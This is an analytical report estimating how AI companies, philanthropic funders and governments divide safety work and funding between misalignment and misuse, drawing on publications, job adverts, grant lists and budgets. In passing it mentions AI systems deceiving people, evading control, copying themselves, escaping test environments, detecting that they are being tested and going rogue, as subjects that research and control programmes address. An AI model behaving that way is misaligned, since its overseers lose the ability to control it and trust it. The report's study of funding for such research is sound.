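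### Is safety's share of published work growing?

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke looked for a trend in safety's share of research at three AI companies. He collected the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He used Gemini, Google's language model, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a title as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve for each company.

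Safety's share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke was most surprised by the decline at Anthropic, which has a reputation for caring most about safety. He concluded that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI by their recent output alone might rank them equally. But the uncertainty is large, and the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do.

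A reader soon pointed out that Finke's program hadn't searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many safety posts that don't appear on its main site. Suppose half of the 86 posts on the main site were about safety and the alignment blog had another 40 safety posts. Including the blog would raise safety's share from 50% to 66%. If Anthropic had gradually moved its safety posts to that blog, the share on the main site would have fallen even if the research hadn't changed. Finke accepted the criticism and said he would need to make a second version.

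He had already suggested another harmless explanation, that the people who build products such as Claude Code had become more vocal. A title is also weak evidence of what a post is about. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, could plausibly be about safety, capabilities or neither. The safety label covers both misalignment and misuse, so even a perfect measurement would leave the split between them unknown.

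Another reader made the more basic objection that frontier developers publish very little of the research that makes their best language models more capable. They do publish scientific work freely, and Google DeepMind does a lot of it, so safety's share of published research looks smaller there than at the other two. Finke asked whether successful capability research would at least appear after six months or so. The reader replied that it rarely appears at all, and that only non-public data could show what fraction of the work on frontier models is about safety.

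If so, safety probably makes up a smaller share of Anthropic's or OpenAI's research than their publications suggest. The problem may be getting worse. Strauss and colleagues saw some signs of a general fall in AI publications between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that the company was holding research back from competitors, and that it had also taken charge of developing Gemini as a product. If developers hide more of their capability research each year, safety's share of published research will rise even if no one does more safety research.

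### What are the companies hiring for?

Job adverts avoid part of this problem, because a company that hires openly has to describe the job. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the jobs open in early March 2026 at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of the openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

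These shares are weak evidence of how much research the companies do. If a company's openings doubled from 300 to 600 while the sales share rose from 17% to 31%, its openings outside sales would still rise from 249 to 414. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one advert might lead to ten hires or to none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or not exist yet.

They don't discuss safety, safeguards or security jobs as groups. But Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job adverts, which it updated on 25 November 2026, according to its *Leading AI companies*. Someone could use the archive to track those jobs over time, which would be better evidence than the snapshots below.

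The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read the careers pages of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic had the most safety openings, mainly for engineers on its Safeguards team. OpenAI's safety openings were mostly in traditional security, and its alignment team advertised no jobs.

This is partly because the author grouped AI safety with trust and safety and security engineering, but counted interpretability and alignment as research. The safety group is therefore largely work against misuse and leaves out many misalignment researchers. Different categories would also explain why the author counted about 40% of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI as sales, well above the Epoch figures.

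*What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an unsigned website that collected adverts in May 2026, counted 58 trust-and-safety jobs at OpenAI. It also counted 195 sales jobs and put them at 29% of the total, so trust and safety would be about 9%. The website is a weak source, although its sales share is close to the 28% that Denain and Hutcheson found. Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 chip-development jobs at OpenAI, or 3% of the total, which implies about 700 openings, with roughly 50 in research. If both counts are about right, OpenAI was looking for at least as many people in trust and safety as in all of its research.

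In July 2026, Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic for jobs preventing AI misuse, on subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to financial scams. These jobs are easy to find because their titles name the harm, which a company spokesperson said was necessary to recruit the right experts. Misalignment research has no such convention, and an advert for a "research engineer" could be for that or for almost anything else. Counting job titles therefore tends to understate misalignment work relative to misuse work, the opposite of what happens with papers.

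Some adverts cover both risks. OpenAI's advert for a *Data Scientist, Safety* in London describes teams that work on misuse, misalignment, fraud and the protection of vulnerable users. The job is in the trust-and-safety department, so a count by department would assign it to misuse. In its advert for *Researcher Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI seeks someone to reduce "harmful or misaligned agent actions" and says applicants need no background in safety or alignment. The researcher would work closely with the capabilities team and might well have come from a capabilities team, so their job title or career history would not reliably identify them as a safety researcher.

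80,000 Hours' 2025 analysis of its specialist job board, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, reports fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI than a year earlier and more at Google DeepMind. This is hard to reconcile with Finke's finding that OpenAI was publishing relatively more on safety, unless the company had already filled its teams. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analysed three years of adverts from the same board and found that information security was a particularly important skill at AI companies. But 80,000 Hours chooses adverts for people who want to reduce the largest risks, so its board omits many ordinary moderation jobs.

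Even less is known about Chinese developers. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compares six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, across eight areas such as coding, robotics and voice. Safety isn't one of them, but the areas are mostly kinds of product, so this doesn't show that the companies weren't hiring for safety.

Adverts also miss people who change jobs within a company. Anthropic didn't need to advertise any jobs to reassign 150 engineers in the spring of 2026, more than four times the number of misuse openings that Axios counted there a few months later.

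### What companies publish and what they keep private

The papers suggest that developers care much more about misalignment, while the adverts suggest that they also do a good deal of hiring to prevent misuse. Publication bias can explain at least part of this difference. A company that explains how it detects dangerous requests helps attackers disguise them. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay private for this reason, and so is probably less neglected than its 10 papers suggest. They see little danger in publishing interpretability research, which also impresses the technical experts a company wants to recruit.

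Much work against misuse wouldn't become a paper even if companies were happy to share it. An investigator who bans a network of fraudsters has finished the job once the accounts are closed, whereas a research scientist is often expected to publish. Counting papers also understates the safeguards research that is published. The 2026 paper on Anthropic's classifiers had 29 authors, but it would count the same as an interpretability paper by two people.

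The size of the bias needed to reverse the result is easy to calculate:

papers on misalignment ÷ papers on misuse = (misalignment staff ÷ misuse staff) × (papers per misalignment worker ÷ papers per misuse worker)

Delaney and colleagues' sample has 1.5 misalignment papers for every misuse paper if human feedback counts as shared work and shared papers count on both sides. If the three companies had four times as many people working on misuse as on misalignment, misalignment staff would have to write six times as many papers per person as misuse staff to produce that ratio, which is easy to believe. At the other extreme, if human feedback counts as misalignment work and shared papers are left out, they would have to write about 120 times as many. Even that isn't absurd if the misuse staff include hundreds of moderators and investigators who never write papers, and if the sample leaves out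 research on deployed systems.

The bias can also favour misuse. Delaney and colleagues describe worries about lawsuits and new rules, which may make a company hesitate to publish evidence that its own models deceive people. Developers also publish reports on how criminals have used their products. Strauss and colleagues complain that these reports deal almost exclusively with malicious use, and cite one in which Anthropic described recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. Counting those reports instead of research papers would make misuse look like the companies' main concern.

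Research papers, though, are probably strongly biased towards misalignment, because alignment research is safer to publish and more likely to be written up as a paper. A company could therefore publish far more papers on misalignment than on misuse and still spend several times more on preventing misuse. It could also spend more on preventing misalignment. Outsiders can't tell which from the papers, because they don't know how many papers each kind of worker produces.

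## What do philanthropic funders pay for?

Many foundations publish the recipient and amount of each grant, so their giving is easier to add up than developers' spending. Splitting the total between misalignment and misuse is harder, because most grants support everything an organisation does.

### From $2 million to more than $500 million

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that spending on AI safety rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $6.56 million in 2016. It forecast $10.5 million for 2017, though McAleese later cited it as giving about $9 million. The estimates cover only groups that explicitly worked on existential risk from superintelligent machines, so they include little spending on misuse. They also include a few researchers at companies, at roughly $300,000 each.

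AI Impacts tried to count money in the year recipients spent it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, awarded a round of grants in 2015, and AI Impacts assumed that recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. McAleese also counts funding, but by the year it was awarded. He therefore counts all of an $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021, although it was meant to last five years.

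McAleese added up grants from the public databases of the largest funders. He counted only work on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and left out work on fairness, privacy, the labour market and disinformation. Excluding disinformation omits some work against ordinary misuse. Where a fund also supports other causes, he counted only part of its giving. To avoid counting money twice, he subtracted what Open Philanthropy had given to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects.

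His estimates for 2024, which he updated in January 2025, are:

| Funder | Amount | Origin of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million | Philanthropy |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million | Philanthropy |
| US National Science Foundation programme | $10 million | Mostly government |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million | OpenAI |
| FLI | $5 million | Philanthropy |
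| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million | Philanthropy |
| AI Safety Fund | $3 million | Mostly AI developers |
| Manifund | $1.5 million | Philanthropy |
| Other | $1 million | Mixed |
| **Total** | **$111.2 million** | |

Excluding the government programme and the two company-backed funds leaves about $88 million. The total also omits developers' own safety teams, which McAleese separately estimated at $32 million a year. He multiplied his guess at each team's size by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. That estimate dates from when Anthropic had 164 employees. The company's safety compute alone probably cost about 11 times as much in the first half of 2026.

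Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives much larger numbers. Manifund runs a platform for funding AI safety projects, and its bulletin profiles the main funders. The amounts listed add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

The fivefold difference overstates how much philanthropic giving grew between 2024 and 2025, because the bulletin includes several funders that McAleese left out. Some funders gave less in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, reports that its total fell from $41 million to $35 million. Its $41 million for 2024 is about twice the total McAleese used. The Long-Term Future Fund recorded only $1.2 million of grants in 2025 and closed in August 2026. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants by the fund since 2017, worth just under $35 million.

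Most of the real growth came from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that its technical AI safety grants more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. But there are at least four figures for what it gave in 2025, depending on what one includes:

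| What the figure covers | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $157 million |
| Public grants from its AI fund | $324 million |
| Commitments to technical safety, security and building the field | $351 million |
| Public grants from its AI fund and its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund | $409 million |

Manifund uses the $409 million figure, which is probably too high for AI safety funding alone. The second fund's name refers to catastrophic risks in general, and some of Coefficient Giving's open calls in this area are for events on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. But the public database also omits some grants.

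The $1 billion that Manifund expects from Coefficient Giving in 2026 has a similar problem, because it is the foundation's allocation for catastrophic risks, which presumably include pandemics. In March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI grants might not increase dramatically that year, because it wanted staff to spend time creating organisations that could use more money later. The grants seem to have increased anyway, and by November its AI fund listed $241 million for 2026. That total leaves out $10 million for a new institute, over $70 million for Redwood Research, and $160 million for the research group Resolution, which Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calls the foundation's largest AI safety grant. Including these brings the total to at least $480 million, though the Redwood grant covers two years.

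Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, may have grown even faster. It directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* reports that it has directed more than $89 million to AI risk since its founding in 2018. Longview's website gave $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026, a rise of $177 million in half a year. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about $350 million. Manifund now expects only $200 million, based on a target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed. If the June figure is right, $200 million looks low, unless one or two unusually large grants explain the first half of the year.

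### Granted, pledged and spent

These totals depend heavily on the stage at which the money is counted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, for example, could be reported as $6 million, $25 million or $34 million. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a headline total of $34.33 million. When the fund published it, recipients had received only $6.15 million of that, as early grants. Another $18.47 million was awaiting payment. The remaining $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too.

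Funders can also receive much more than they spend. FLI received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021. One reader of McAleese's count guessed the donation would pay for $30 million of grants in 2024, but McAleese later put FLI's grants that year at $5 million. In 2025 they came to $7.08 million.

Recipients' announcements count much of the same money again. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organisation secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round included $919,000 for FAR.AI, of which $719,000 was a matching pledge.

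Money can also pass through two funders. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact, the training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot has since started making grants. By November 2026 it had given $9.15 million to 1,276 people and projects. If some of that money came from Coefficient Giving, it appears twice, under Coefficient Giving in 2025 and under BlueDot in 2026. BlueDot also funds biosecurity, so not all of the $9.15 million is AI safety money.

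### Is biosecurity money AI money?

Coefficient Giving doesn't divide its AI fund into misalignment and misuse. A copy of the fund's description on Longterm Wiki lists risks from "misuse, accidents, loss of control, and other problems". Comparing the whole AI fund with the biosecurity fund therefore wouldn't be an accurate comparison of misalignment and misuse spending.

The biosecurity fund is probably the smaller of the two. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to about a dozen causes in 2025. Subtracting the $409 million leaves roughly $600 million for everything else, and a good part of that will have gone to global health and farm animal welfare.

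By a rough calculation, spending on misuse would equal spending on misalignment only if the biosecurity fund spent $157 million on preventing AI misuse. This assumes that the $157 million for technical safety all went to misalignment and that the other $167 million in the AI fund was shared work. The result is the same under all three counting rules, since each adds the same amount of shared money to both sides. However, some technical grants probably pay for research on jailbreaks. If a third of the technical money were for misuse, the biosecurity fund would need to contribute only about $52 million.

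Little of the biosecurity fund seems to be specifically about AI. Its strategy has four parts: protective equipment such as respirators, buildings that are harder for pathogens to spread in, systems that detect any pathogen, and fast medical countermeasures. A respirator helps protect people whether a virus is natural, designed by a terrorist with a chatbot's help, or released by a misaligned AI system. These measures reduce the harm from both misuse and misalignment, but Coefficient Giving would have good reason to pay for them even if AI didn't exist.

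Five grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, mostly from around 2024, total $6.1 million. They include $427,900 for research on antivirals at the University of Utah, $141,222 for a fellowship and $43,484 for a retreat on the Biological Weapons Convention. None of the grant titles mentions AI, but $5.1 million is general support for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that also works on AI policy. Depending on how the think tank used its money, the AI share of these five grants could be anywhere from zero to more than half. Five grants are also too few to represent the fund.

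Some funding for work on AI and biology comes from AI budgets rather than biosecurity budgets. Longview's AI programme, for example, has funded groups that study whether AI could accelerate biological misuse. An estimate of misuse spending that counts only biosecurity funds would miss this work.

### Sorting one list of grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant list allows a closer look because it names 88 grants with their amounts. Nearly all are for general support, so a breakdown has to classify the recipients rather than their projects.

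*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) separates AI from other causes. The author checked each organisation's website and assigned it to one or two causes. The minimum for each cause counts only funding for organisations that clearly focus on it, the maximum counts funding for every organisation that might, and the best guess is the midpoint. AI gets about $29.4 million, or 86% of the funding, with a range of $28.2 million to $30.6 million. Biosecurity gets about $2.6 million, and the rest goes to causes such as fertility and longevity.

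The next table separates the AI recipients by risk. An organisation counts under misalignment only if it mainly does research or training on how to make AI systems do what people intend, or if, like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it exists because of that problem. Policy groups, forecasters, journalists and organisations that test models count as shared or unclear. The figure for other causes comes from the cause-area analysis.

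| Group | Largest recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (12 grants) | MIRI, $1.61 million; PIBBSS, $1.01 million; ACS Research, $0.71 million | $5.4 million |
| Biosecurity (3 grants) | SecureDNA, $1.5 million; SecureBio, $0.75 million | $2.3 million |
| Shared or unclear | AI Futures Project, $2.04 million; AI Policy Institute, $1.64 million; Lightcone Infrastructure, $1.31 million | $24.4 million |
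| Other causes | Ovelle Bio, $0.67 million | $2.3 million |

No recipient outside biosecurity clearly works mainly on misuse, so the ratio of misalignment to misuse spending depends on whether the three biosecurity grants count as spending against AI misuse. SecureDNA has the strongest case for being counted, because it screens orders for synthetic DNA, which a terrorist would need with or without a chatbot's help with planning. The table shows how many dollars went to misalignment for each dollar that went to misuse.

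| Rule for shared money | Biosecurity counts as misuse | Biosecurity left out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 2.3 | No misuse grants |
| Split it evenly | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Count it on both sides | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Preventing misalignment gets more money than preventing misuse in every cell, but 71% of the money is shared or unclear, so an uneven split could reverse the result. Even with biosecurity counted as misuse, misalignment still gets more if at least 44% of the shared money goes toward it. That seems likely, since Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which make more sense against AI systems that escape control than against criminals who use AI.

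Misalignment's lead over biosecurity depends largely on matching pledges, which make up $2.9 million of its $5.4 million, including most of MIRI's grant and nearly all of PIBBSS's. None of the three biosecurity grants includes a matching pledge. If no other donors had given, misalignment would have received $2.5 million and biosecurity $2.3 million, and the ratio between them, excluding shared money, would have fallen from 2.3 to 1.1.

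This fund reflects the views of one donor and twelve advisers, and other funders have different priorities. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that gave about $30 million in 2025, names preventing misuse as one of its three aims within AI safety, along with AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. The Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin lists loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and concentration of power. Its co-founder has promised €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year.

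A larger database doesn't yet sort grants reliably by cause. *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, when it tracked $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, including rough estimates for funders that don't report their grants. By November the total was $3.5 billion, though some of the increase may come from finding older grants. Manifund's *Trace* says that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that they may be wrong. It estimates that one fund has given $47 million, but lists individual grants for only 9% of that money.

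### Grants backed by AI companies

Frontier developers have paid for some outside research, but on a small scale. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It started with more than $10 million, and its whole budget was less than Anthropic may now spend on safety compute in a week. Its main purpose was to develop better ways to evaluate models and to attack them to find weaknesses, which can help against either misalignment or misuse. The fund paid out most of the money in 2024 and 2025, has named no new recipients in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

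OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme from December 2023, focused much more clearly on misalignment. They paid for research on interpretability, on supervising models that people find hard to check, and on whether a weak model can train a stronger one to behave well. In McAleese's figures for 2024, they were worth more than three times as much as the AI Safety Fund's grants.

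More recently, companies have funded research in other ways. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026. Most of the topics it names, such as models escaping a test environment or detecting that they are being tested, concern misalignment. In October, Nvidia promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The security research could include a good deal of work against misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI also contribute to a pooled alignment fund run by the British government.

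### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has promised much more than any of these funds. It plans to invest over $1 billion across its programmes within a year, measured by the grant agreements it approves rather than the cash it pays out. Inside Philanthropy reported in September 2026 that the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million, approved agreements worth over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. All these figures include money for curing diseases and supporting civil society.

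The foundation funds AI safety through a programme called AI resilience. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under the programme, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. Manifund's estimate that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 is therefore quite speculative.

The programme covers resilience to biological threats and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only model safety is likely to include much work on misalignment. If the foundation divided the $130 million equally among the four areas, each would get $32.5 million, and misalignment would receive at most a quarter of the programme. The actual division could be quite different. The foundation has appointed a head of bio-resilience but was still advertising for a model safety programme officer in November, so its biology work may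 be further along.

### What might come from Anthropic's founders and staff?

The potential donations from people at Anthropic are larger still, but much less certain. The company's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Longterm Wiki, which is a weak source for a claim of this size. Using Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, the wiki estimates that the company could eventually produce between $27 billion and $76 billion for causes associated with effective altruism, after allowing for the chance that some of the money never arrives.

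The founders have pledged to give money away, but not specifically to AI safety. Effective altruists also support global health and animal welfare, and there doesn't seem to be a public plan for how much the founders would give to AI safety or how they would divide it between misalignment and misuse. None of this money should therefore be counted as current spending on either risk.

Some people in the field are already preparing for more funding. *We're building grantmaking.ai* predicts that billions of dollars will flow into AI safety, partly from employees of AI developers, and argues that there are too few people and systems to distribute the money well. Grantmaking.ai's first round gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants.

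If donors gave 1% of the pledged wealth to AI safety each year, that would be $270 million by the wiki's lower estimate, almost half of what Manifund's listed funders gave in 2025. If all of it went to work on one risk, it could easily exceed the differences between misalignment and misuse funding in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list.

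## What do governments pay for?

Governments publish what they give their AI institutes, but they don't divide the money between misalignment and misuse. They also pay for defences against disease and hacking, which limit the damage from AI misuse and cost far more than the institutes do. The ratio of government spending on misalignment to spending on misuse depends mostly on whether those defences are counted as misuse spending.

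### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK government's technology department. It tests leading AI models before and after release and studies how to reduce their risks. The institute says it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, strategy and operations staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, so £66 million may understate the resources it can use.

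McAleese lists only 50 full-time-equivalent staff at the institute. Raising that to 100 would increase his technical total from 604 to 654, but it wouldn't help estimate the ratio of misalignment to misuse spending, since the institute works on both risks.

The institute gives seven examples of its research areas, which fall roughly like this:

| Research area | What the researchers study | Main risk |
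|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much AI systems can help with cyberattacks | Misuse |
| Safeguards | How well current measures prevent misuse | Misuse |
| Alignment | How reliably AI systems behave as intended | Misalignment |
| Control | How to oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned | Misalignment |
| Autonomy | Whether systems can do AI research, copy themselves or evade control | Misalignment |
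| Human influence | How AI systems could change people's views | Both |
| Societal resilience | How society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI | Both |

If each area received an equal share of the £66 million, misalignment would get about £28 million, misuse £19 million and shared work £19 million. An equal division is only a guess, since the institute doesn't publish a budget for each team. The list also omits areas such as biological weapons, although the institute has helped test Anthropic's classifiers. One more misuse area would give each risk three, so an even split between the two risks is probably as reasonable as any other guess.

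### Did the new name change the work?

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, which sounds like a shift from misalignment towards misuse.

The first grant programme under the new name partly fits that impression. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million fund offering up to £200,000 per project to study open questions in AI security and safety. The article gives misuse as an example, but the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also mentioned human oversight of autonomous systems, which is mainly a misalignment problem.

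That summer the institute launched a larger fund, the Alignment Project, devoted entirely to misalignment. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that misaligned systems could act "in ways beyond our ability to control", according to the journalist Greenberg. The institute also still lists alignment and control among its research areas. The new name therefore seems to have changed how ministers describe the institute more than what its researchers study, although money could have moved between teams without outsiders noticing.

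### Grants for alignment research

The Alignment Project is the clearest example of a government paying to prevent misalignment. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) puts the fund at £27 million and announces its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Grants are capped at £1 million and would average £450,000 if the first round used all the money.

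It isn't entirely clear how much of the money the fund has handed out. The UK government said the £27 million would become available and that a second round would open. The Alignment Project says it awarded over £27 million in the first round alone, in which case the second round would need new money.

Much of the fund may not be British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and philanthropists also contributed, so governments gave less than £21.4 million. The government funders include Canada's AI safety institute and an Australian ministry. A worldwide total for spending on misalignment should count OpenAI's £5.6 million only once, under either the company or the fund. The AI Security Institute's contribution could also be double-counted, because it may come out of the institute's £66 million.

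Two other public programmes mostly concern misalignment. The UK research agency ARIA runs Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has given grants for research on safe machine learning. McAleese valued these grants at $10 million for 2024, including a little philanthropic money.

### The American centre

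The US equivalent of the British institute also used to be an AI Safety Institute. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards.

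CAISI's priorities do seem to have changed with its name. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to use American AI, tracking competition with China, making deployment secure, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Alignment isn't on the list, though the last two areas could include some work on misalignment.

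CAISI is also much smaller than the British institute. Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at NIST in the 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's existing annual funding at $11 million and requests a $16 million increase, to $27 million.

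*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million. The extra million probably comes from inflation. NIST requested $73.0 million for AI as a whole in 2027, which is $17.0 million more than Congress approved for 2026, or $16.1 million more after adjusting for rising costs. Congress had not yet passed the 2027 budget when Gates and Szakal presented these figures in June 2026.

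Most of the new money seems more relevant to preventing misuse than misalignment. About $11 million would pay for quick tests of what American and foreign models can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. NIST mentions cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, but capability tests like these also help against misalignment. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values", which has little to do with either risk.

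The request includes 34 new posts, which NIST expects to amount to 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because hiring takes time. Two are for senior specialists in offensive hacking. Most of the others have general titles, such as "AI research scientist", and none has "alignment" in the title. As with developers' job adverts, posts with general titles can still involve work on misalignment.

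The highest salary among these posts is $169,279, just over half the minimum that OpenAI offered its biological and chemical risk researcher, so a million dollars buys more staff time in government than at a frontier developer. But salaries and benefits account for only about $5.1 million of the $16 million increase. The rest would pay for things like research contracts, outside services and equipment, so counting only the new staff would miss about two-thirds of the increase.

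### The EU AI Office

The European AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, but it also promotes the use of AI in health, robotics and industry. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff in six units, only one of which is for AI safety. In 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had over 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

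The office has been growing, but from a small staff. In an article from around early 2025, Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put its staff at about 85, of whom only about 30 were implementing the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. He compared this with over 150 at the British institute, which had no such law to enforce. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people at the end of July 2026 to monitor AI companies. These may be largely the same people as the 35 recruits planned for that year according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, so counting both groups would probably count many people twice.

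According to McNeil, the Commission lists five systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents. Loss of control is a misalignment risk, while cyberattacks and CBRN incidents are mostly misuse risks. An official who checks whether a developer has managed its systemic risks has to consider all five, so most of the safety unit's work covers both misalignment and misuse.

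Virkkunen said that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This doesn't necessarily mean the unit focuses on misuse, because checking whether a developer can keep its own model inside a test environment takes similar skills.

### Adding biodefence and cyber defence

The UK's Budget of autumn 2026 makes it possible to compare AI institutes with broader defences, because it has new money for both. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, along with three other efforts to protect the country:

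- £165 million for biosecurity, made up of £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's cyber defences
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy

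techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by a technology trade association, adds these up to more than £415 million for AI security. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also mentions £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. That brings the total to £455 million.

HM Treasury doesn't specify how many years these sums cover. The AI Security Institute's annual budget will rise from £66 million to £106 million if the £120 million covers three years, or to £186 million if it covers only one. The ratio of spending on the two risks depends less on the period, as long as it is roughly the same for all the sums.

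As a rough calculation, if the institute divides its £120 million evenly between misalignment and misuse, and the unit for rogue agents counts entirely as misalignment, then misalignment gets £100 million and misuse £60 million, excluding the £295 million for biosecurity and cyber defence. The table shows the totals under different ways of counting that £295 million.

| Treatment of the £295 million | Misalignment | Misuse | Misuse spending per £1 on misalignment |
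|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | £100 million | £60 million | £0.60 |
| Count all of it as misuse | £100 million | £355 million | £3.55 |
| Count biosecurity as misuse and split cyber defence evenly | £165 million | £290 million | £1.76 |
| Split all of it evenly | £247.5 million | £207.5 million | £0.84 |

In the first two rows, the British government spends 1.7 times as much of the new money on misalignment as on misuse if the broader defences are excluded. But if those defences count as misuse prevention, it spends more than three times as much on misuse as on misalignment.

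The other assumptions matter much less in the second row. Even if the institute spent the whole £120 million on misalignment, misuse would still get 1.8 times as much. Adding an assumed £50 million for ARIA's programme would lower the ratio from 3.55 to about 2.4. In the first row, the result could depend on how the institute divides its money. If it spent only a quarter of its new money on misalignment, misuse would get £90 million and misalignment £70 million.

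Two further sums could raise the misuse total. Professional Security lists £154 million to strengthen cyber defences, but doesn't make clear whether this includes the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre. With all cyber money counted as misuse prevention, the ratio of misuse to misalignment spending would be 3.8 if the £154 million includes the £130 million and 5.1 if it doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits aren't public money and probably cost the companies less than their face value.

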